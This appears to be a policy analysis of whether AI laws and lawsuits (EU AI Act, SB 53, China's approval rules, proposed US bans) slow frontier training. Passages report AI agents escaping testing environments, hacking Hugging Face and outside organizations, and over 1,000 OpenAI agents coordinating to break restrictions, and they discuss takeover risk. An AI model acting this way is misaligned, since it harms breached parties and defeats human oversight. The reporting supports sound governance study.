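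The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk," meaning possible large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer must test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers it runs on. These duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, even if it trained the model elsewhere.

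The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the EU postponed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The delay does not affect enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

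California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, while New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster.

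### Whether a duty can hold up a training run

None of the four laws requires a developer to get permission before training. The EU's notice requirement comes closest. A developer must estimate its total compute before the main pretraining run and, if it expects to cross the threshold, tell the Commission within two weeks. It does not have to wait for a reply. It can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but the duties still apply while the Commission considers this.

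| Duty | Where | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of crossing the threshold | EU | None |
| Documentation and summary of training data | EU | None, only paperwork |
| Copyright policy | EU | Can remove some data |
| Risk assessment | EU | Can stop a run if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| Security | EU | Can postpone a run if the protections are not ready |
| Published safety framework | The three states | Depends on what the developer promises |
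| Incident reports | All four | None directly |
| Independent audits | Illinois | None directly |

The copyright policy is the only duty that takes away an input to training. It must cover the opt-outs that European law lets website owners declare, even if the developer trains outside Europe. Experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that losing the opted-out text does little harm to general ability, at least in small models. The Commission has said that developers need not retrain models from before August 2025 where retraining would be impossible or disproportionately hard.

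Risk assessment could in principle stop a training run. Most leading developers demonstrate compliance through the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commits them to stop under some conditions, but each developer judges its own model, after already spending a lot of money on it.

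SB 53 can similarly make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a company's framework says it will pause training until certain safeguards are ready, continuing without them would break the law. But the company can weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also only $1 million, or 0.1 percent of a $1 billion training budget, so a company would probably worry much more about the publicity.

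### Do the EU duties apply before release?

The Commission considers that a model's life begins at the start of the main pretraining run, and expects developers to assess risks from then on. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If the courts read this exclusion broadly, the EU's duties would have little force until a developer was ready to market a model.

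In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the resulting investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the research exemption places such testing outside the Act.

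The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the incidents, including how they had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A developer that already sells in Europe has good reason to answer, because the Commission can order it to withdraw a model from the market. That power gives the Commission some influence over how the developer trains its next model, even if the Act doesn't strictly apply to that model yet.

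The AI Office would still find it hard to check the answers. Several civil society groups complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, including how much compute they used. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the EU's research center, discusses how officials might verify training runs, including undeclared ones. The office would also need more people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that its planned staff and budget look inadequate, and a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

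American courts could interfere with training more directly than the threshold laws do. In November 2026 advocacy groups sued AI companies to freeze their models (Scripps News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, 2026). Days later California sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). These cases have only just begun. An order to stop development would affect a frontier developer far more than missing a required report would, but judges are usually reluctant to grant one.

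### What compliance costs

There are few good public estimates of what these laws cost a frontier developer. A generous guess is that a company assigns 100 people to compliance at $500,000 each, for a total of $50 million a year. This is about 0.04 percent of the roughly $120 billion a year that OpenAI plans to spend on compute.

For a smaller company with a training budget of $1 billion, compliance would cost 5 percent of that budget. If all of the money came out of training, and the budget was growing 3.5-fold a year, the company would fall about two weeks behind. That probably overstates the delay, because compliance mostly takes up the time of lawyers and researchers rather than chips, the same staff and documents can serve several models, and the company would need many of the safety researchers anyway.

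A large EU fine would be more serious. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion, enough to pay for a large training run. But the Commission has presented its approach as gradual and cooperative, and a company can avoid the fine by complying.

No developer is publicly known to have delayed, shrunk or moved a frontier training run because of a compute threshold. Companies that lobby against these laws would have a strong reason to publicize such a case, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that the laws have not slowed training much. But the EU has been able to impose fines for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. A developer could also have chosen a smaller run without disclosing why.

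### Where thresholds miss

The American threshold already seems to miss some frontier models. McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they don't count as frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still be covered if it has trained or started training a larger model, but the duty to publish a report with each new release applies only to models above the threshold. The low figures seem to come from better algorithms, not from an attempt to avoid the law. Most of these models presumably still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

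Both the EU and California count post-training compute, so a developer has to add the compute for reinforcement learning to that for pretraining. In the EU, it must also count the compute it used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It can leave out failed experiments and research that only helped its staff learn how to train more efficiently. That is a sensible way to account for a single model, but a developer could make a large algorithmic advance without moving any closer to the threshold.

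Laws based on training compute also don't account for how long a model reasons about each question. If a company lets its model reason for 100 times as long, the model may solve much harder problems, but its training compute stays the same. Caputo argues that the EU threshold could capture the gains from this reasoning only if regulators considerably stretched the meaning of compute used for training.

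Distillation exposes a bigger gap. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the model that wrote it. Suppose that a model with 200 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the calculation is:

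2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) + 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 4.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is less than half of the EU threshold, even though the small model may have learned a great deal from a model far above that threshold. If the developer sells only the small model, the strictest duties might never apply unless the Commission intervenes.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute, and change the compute threshold without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology has to advise by January 1, 2027 on whether the definitions in the state's frontier AI law need updating, but only the legislature can change them.

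A developer might also deliberately stay just below a threshold. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on AI regulation in 2023, compare this to American bank customers who split up large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. The EU rules leave some room for this because they allow estimates to be off by 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

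Splitting the work is harder for a single company. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) raises the problem of models that differ only by a little fine-tuning. The Commission addresses this by treating everything a developer does to a model after pretraining as part of the same model. But a different company can use up to a third of the original compute to modify the model without taking on the developer's duties. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 2 × 10²⁵, twice the EU threshold.

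Still, a company trying to lead the field would be unwise to hold its compute down just to avoid these duties, because it would save some paperwork but fall behind the frontier. If it started level with its rivals and kept its compute constant while theirs grew fivefold a year, it would have a fifth as much as they did after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Staying below the threshold makes more sense for a company that is already behind and wants to sell a cheaper model.

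Thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 3.5 times more efficient each year, abilities that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 2.3 × 10²³ three years later. A fixed threshold would then exclude some models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while including more of the largest models each year as budgets grow.

### One federal law or many state laws

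Developers argue that the number of laws slows them down more than any single duty does. Each state can define an incident differently, set its own deadline and ask for its own audit. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Congressman Peters supports replacing a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform national standards.

So far the patchwork consists of three states with broadly similar laws. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, as long as it uses the broader definition of an incident. Many of the duties also match what the leading developers were already doing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 now requires. The developers would have a better case if many more states passed laws with conflicting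 technical requirements, such as incompatible tests required before training, but that hasn't happened yet.

Trump tried to limit state AI laws in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so only Congress or the courts could fully override these laws. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

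They introduced a narrower version in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would still override state safeguards and would give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

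Congress has not passed an override, so SB 53 remains in force and the other two state laws are due to take effect on schedule. The FRONTIER Act would probably change the pace of training very little because it would replace state paperwork with similar federal paperwork. A Senate draft from September could affect it more, because it would reportedly override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models, which none of the three state laws does (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

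## Restrictions on releasing and using models

Regulators can also restrict how models are released and used after training. They can require approval before a developer releases a model, penalize the developer for harm the model causes, or impose duties on organizations that use the model, such as banks and hospitals. The developer has already finished the training run by then, so a restriction on release can only slow later runs.

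### How a blocked release could slow the next model

A developer that can't release a model loses revenue it could spend on chips. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80 percent of it from businesses that pay by usage. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so a ban on business use would reduce Anthropic's income almost at once. Losing a single customer has a much smaller effect. In June, after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon said it had shifted two-thirds or more of its AI work to other models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's revenue still rose 47 percent in the following quarter.

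A developer whose release is blocked also loses user data that it could have trained on, such as programmers' decisions to accept or reject a suggestion. But a popular developer has far more of this data than it needs. A hypothetical developer with 500 million users who each have ten conversations a week would still have 4.5 billion conversations a week after losing a tenth of its users. The loss matters more if the blocked country supplies most of the data in its language. Even so, Meta's eleven-month pause in training on European posts had no visible effect on its next models.

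These laws could also discourage investment. Investors pay for data centers years before the models that will run there exist, so they have to guess how much those models will earn. If they expect long approval delays or huge damages, they will invest less now, which could slow training before the law blocks any release. This may be the largest of these effects, because frontier developers spend far ahead of their income.

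### Using a model without releasing it

A ban on release doesn't normally stop a developer from using the model internally. Its researchers can have the model write code for the next training run, generate and grade practice problems, propose experiments and check the results. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes a developer using one model to discover a better design for the next. It also gives the hypothetical case of a developer using a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets, which could replace some of the lost sales.

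Anthropic already expects its models to speed up its own research. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company said in its November 2 filing that it might "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." On November 10 it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing's first version, concludes that using AI to improve AI is the company's core business plan.

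Withholding a model could even speed up research for a while. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. If it stopped serving customers and gave the chips it uses for that to its researchers, they would have about 25 percent more compute. It couldn't do this for long without the revenue, but a developer waiting a few months for approval could use some of its idle chips for research.

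### Late launches in Europe

Companies have launched many AI products late in the European Union, or not at all. Some well-known cases date from 2023 to 2025.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 21, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | 16 weeks | Irish regulator's privacy questions |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 11, 2023 | May 14, 2024 | 10 months | No specific law named |
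| Meta AI assistant | September 27, 2023 | March 20, 2025 | Nearly 18 months | Complex European rules |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 25, 2024 | Withheld | – | Unpredictable European rules |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 9, 2024 | February 28, 2025 | 12 weeks | No specific law named |

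At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for four weeks.

A company's stated reason for not releasing a product is weak evidence of the actual cause, because blaming the law puts pressure on regulators and lets the company avoid admitting that the product wasn't ready. One way to check is to look for a place where the same company faced a different law, or where the law didn't cover the same product.

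Apple's case passes this test fairly well. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, applied to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac in October 2024, five months before they could use it on an iPhone. However, the update that brought it to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so most Europeans would have waited until then for a version in their own language even without the law.

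Britain is another comparison, because its privacy law is nearly identical to the EU's. Google and Anthropic both launched their chatbots in Britain months before they launched in the EU. The wording of privacy law can't explain that difference, though the way regulators applied it might. OpenAI kept Sora out of both Britain and the EU, so the EU's AI Act can't fully explain that decision. Companies also launch in stages for commercial reasons, such as the need for translation and customer support, or a shortage of chips to serve new users.

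None of these delays slowed the training of the model itself, which the developer had already finished and released elsewhere. Their effect on later models depends on how much income the developer loses. If the EU supplied a fifth of a developer's revenue, a six-month delay of all its products there would cost it 10 percent of a year's revenue. Most of the delays in the table were shorter and usually affected one product.

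### Approval before release in China

China goes further than the EU by requiring approval in advance. Since August 15, 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion.

The assessment covers training data as well as the finished model. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. They also had to write at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 questions, and refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a separate list of forbidden ones. Much of the banned content is political. A company that fails can filter its data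 or adjust the model in post-training, which is inconvenient but takes far less compute than pretraining again.

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023 and opened it to the general public on August 31, five and a half months later. The law may not explain all of that delay, because the approval rules took effect 16 days before the public launch. Regulators had published a draft in April, so Baidu may have waited for the final rules, or it may have used the time to improve a product that had disappointed people in March. Invited testers and business customers had access in the meantime.

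Baidu kept developing its next model during the wait and presented Ernie 4.0 on October 17, less than seven weeks after the public launch of Ernie Bot. The Chinese rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train and use a model internally while its application is pending. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. The approval requirement restricts what Chinese chatbots may say, but there is little sign that it has held back training. The shortage of chips is a much better explanation for China's lag.

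### Lawsuits and the federal inquiry

American authorities mostly act after release, through consumer protection law. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. The main charge is deception, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

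OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. All the allegations may predate the version for teenagers it introduced in August, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

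Most of these claims concern how OpenAI describes its products and treats users. A court could order better age checks, clearer warnings or more testing before release, all of which OpenAI could do while training its next model. Iowa's suit also includes a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If that claim succeeded, a state court could restrict work that takes place before release. An order about children's data could also remove some chats from future training sets.

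Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers on social media, which covered claims by nearly every state. If OpenAI had to pay as much and took it all from one year's planned compute budget of roughly $120 billion, it would lose 15 percent of that year's compute. With budgets growing 3.5-fold a year, that would set it back about a month and a half. Eight or nine states would probably settle for much less than nearly all of them did, but OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

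The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each 50-page subpoena covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Its IPO filing also describes its potential liability for what AI agents do (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

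A company selling shares has to disclose almost anything that could go wrong, so the warning is not a forecast. The effect of a design change would depend on which stage of training it affected. Anthropic could probably use post-training to teach a model to refuse more requests or to ask before it acts. An order about data would be more serious. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Everalbum was a small company with a narrow product, and the FTC has not yet accused Anthropic or OpenAI of anything comparable.

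Investors don't seem very worried about the legal risk. On November 17, after these disclosures, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Two days later, investors bought 980 million at $83, for a total of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. They may have underestimated the risk, but it did not keep them from paying for more compute.

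### What losing a tenth of revenue would do

Anthropic's accounts can be used to estimate how losing a market would affect its compute. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Of the $895 billion, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

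If legal restrictions cut Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent from its third-quarter rate for a year, the company would lose $1.7 billion a quarter, or $6.8 billion in all.

| | Investors or savings cover the loss | All of it comes out of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending over 12 months | $70 billion | $63.2 billion |
| Change | None | –9.7% |
| Delay, with budgets growing 3.5-fold a year | None | About one month |

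The middle column is more realistic for now. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That is more than 20 times the loss, and the company has sold shares since. If losing the market also lowered its share price by 10 percent, Anthropic could raise the same amount by selling 11 percent more shares.

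If investors refused, Anthropic would find it hard to cut its compute evenly, because it owes much of the money regardless of how much compute it uses. It would probably start with short-term rentals, which cost $5 billion in the third quarter. These are much more expensive than its long-term contracts, so cutting $1.7 billion of them would remove fewer chips than the table implies. Anthropic would also need less compute to serve customers, and could use some of the compute this freed for research.

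Slower growth is a greater danger than a one-off loss of revenue. At 47 percent growth a quarter, a one-off loss of 10 percent sets Anthropic's revenue back by only about 25 days. But if restrictions reduced quarterly growth from 47 to 37 percent, revenue would be 25 percent lower after a year than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening. Revenue at the third-quarter rate, $68 billion a year, wouldn't cover the next year's $70 billion even if Anthropic had no other expenses, so the company needs new customers or investors' money. Investors who expected slower growth might well stop covering the difference.

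Commercial pressure can have similar effects. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly a third of the quarterly loss in this example.

### Rules for the companies that use AI

A government can reduce a developer's sales without regulating the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this argument against laws that place the main duties on users. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to insurance, health care and other services.

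The difficulty is that so much counts as a decision. An employer that advertises a job on social media relies on an algorithm to choose who sees the advertisement. On a literal reading of the bill, the employer might have to write an impact assessment for the post, or for using a chatbot to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with a small business, although they say the bill exempted small businesses. A large employer would face the same problem.

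They expect some companies to avoid AI because of the paperwork, and others to let only senior managers decide where to use it. Staff would then have less freedom to experiment, which is how organizations often discover what a new general-purpose technology is good for. Suppose an assessment costs $20,000. A bank that expects to save $2 million would pay for it, but a department that expects to save $15,000 would not, so the developer would keep its large sales but lose many small ones.

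This is plausible, but the paper does not estimate how many sales developers would lose. It also argues for regulating large developers directly, and the comparison supports that argument. The Texas bill never became law, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown about twelvefold in a year despite the rules that did become law. Laws like HB 1709 would have to deter many customers before a frontier developer ordered fewer chips.

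### Slow adoption and slow training

Organizations can be slow to adopt AI even without such laws. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want institutions to reform. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of the status quo.

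Their argument is about adoption and is compatible with very fast training. Suppose a hospital takes three years to approve a model, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run will use 125 times as much compute by the time the hospital starts using the model. And if every developer stopped training models tomorrow, companies would still spend years finding uses for the ones they already have.

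Slow adoption would slow training only if it left developers short of money, and revenue equal to a small share of the economy is enough to prevent that. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue equals about 0.2 percent of US economic output. Even if most organizations barely used AI, a developer could have enough customers to finance a frontier model, especially while investors are willing to pay in advance.

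AI research is also an unusual case of adoption, because developers can use their own models as soon as training finishes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Research involves both, since a computer can check whether code runs, but deciding which experiment should get a month of chip time takes judgment. If models remain much worse at such decisions, human researchers will also limit the pace of training. Otherwise, developers could move much faster while hospitals and banks are still completing their impact assessments.

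## Proposals to slow or stop training by law

The United States has never had a law meant to slow domestic AI development. In 2026 several members of Congress proposed one, and more than a thousand employees of the leading developers asked the government to prepare in case it ever needs one.

### The open letter

The employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28. It soon had 1,171 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

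In a letter, 1,134 AI staff asked the US for an option to slow AI development later, without asking anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk did ask the industry to slow down, but President Trump rejected the idea two days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with China's leader, Xi Jinping (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). The staff letter has no legal force, and Trump is unlikely to act on it because he opposes a slowdown.

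### The bills

Senator Bernie Sanders, sponsor of the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

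The bill might also outlaw models that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the text, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate such research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would spare narrow medical software, for instance, but developers might have to delete their best general-purpose models or remove the forbidden abilities. Removing a model's ability to do AI research would probably also make it a worse programmer.

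Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers can't be sure which traits a model will have until they have trained it, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against any large training run.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It has not become law, and if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

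Casar has since argued for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In November he called a "skinny bill" against RSI a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. The skinny bill is still only an idea. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his bill with Sanders, which uses the term once without defining it.

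Defining recursive self-improvement (RSI) is difficult because frontier developers already have models write code for the next training run. A ban on all AI assistance would stop much of their research, but developers could easily comply with a ban on AI research done without human involvement by having an employee approve each step.

Representative Ro Khanna has planned another bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which Stan (2026) describes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves. The agency would also license model training and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. A training license would go further than any of the EU and state laws now in force. Khanna had shared only a summary of the bill by late September.

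### Four ways to pace American developers

The bills leave most of the mechanics to a future agency. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes four possible mechanisms in more detail. The group calls its proposals tentative and would start with the simplest before moving toward the more demanding ones. It would use either the compute shares or the nine-month rule, but not both.

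| Option | Input it limits | Who would check | Main weakness, according to the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute for training and research | Auditors, who would mostly confirm that chips serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data, and people could keep making models cheaper to run |
| Minimum compute shares for customers (70%) and published safety research (25%) | Compute for making models more capable | Auditors with extensive access inside the companies | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is worth least |
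| Only models at least nine months old may assist AI research | AI labor in research | Auditors who can see how staff use the models | It limits speed rather than risk, and exceptions for safety work could be abused |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Any activity that assessors find too dangerous | Several outside assessors with employee-level access | It relies on judgment, which companies could pressure and officials could misuse |

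During a pause, a company could use its compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. This rule would be easy to check, but it would stop the company from using its chips for its own safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research but doubts that officials could quickly learn to tell it from work on capabilities.

The compute shares would leave developers 5 percent of their compute for training and experiments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research and development as on serving customers. If it bought similar chips for both, research used about 80 percent of its compute, and capability research could fall to a sixteenth of that amount. Anthropic would also need its customers to use three and a half times as much compute as they did then.

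A company could try to get around the minimum by having a customer generate training data and sell it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. It would also require them to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. If a developer secretly used its safety share to improve capabilities, all its competitors could then copy the work. But developers might keep their best code out of the safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to real models. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the publication rules work.

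The nine-month rule, like China's lag, matters more when AI progresses faster. A nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 41 percent as long as the newest model can if task length doubles every seven months, but only 17 percent as long if it doubles every three and a half. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to object to the rule, because they would expect it to change little. The rule would also let the public use a model before the developer could use it for research. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project post worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models behave well. The commenter also asked when training ends, which is unclear if a developer keeps adjusting a model after release.

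The risk ceiling is the group's preferred option if officials can carry it out well. Its example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month for each company. The group supposes that AI would need 18 months at full speed to get from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task. It also supposes a 75 percent chance that AI would irreversibly take over along the way, which a good system of risk limits could reduce to about 40 percent. Three companies at the ceiling for 18 months would produce a total risk of:

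1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

That is close to the target, but pacing is meant to lengthen the period. Over 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly limit of just under 0.6 percent. Either figure is far higher than the aviation standard that the AI Futures Project cites, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

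### The argument for slowing down

The case for a deliberate limit depends on six claims:

1. AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can control it.
2. Extra time would reduce the danger by enough to justify the lost benefits.
3. Slowing American developers would not simply give the lead to another country.
4. A law could take effect in time.
5. It would slow capabilities even if algorithms kept improving.
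6. Officials would use their new power for its stated purpose.

There is now some direct evidence for the danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Reason reports that in November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A doubling is far from a runaway process, and progress on open-ended research could remain much slower. But the argument depends only on a serious chance of losing control, and these events make that chance hard to dismiss.

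### What a delay would cost

A slowdown would delay the benefits of the next models. If better AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, about a sixth of the total, a one-year delay would mean ten million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. The AI Futures Project expects far larger reductions in risk, but someone who thinks the risk is close to zero would reject even a short pause.

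By the same reasoning, a permanent ban is much harder to defend, because the lost benefits grow every year but the risk can't fall below zero. Marcus (2026) takes roughly this position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and wants an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country.

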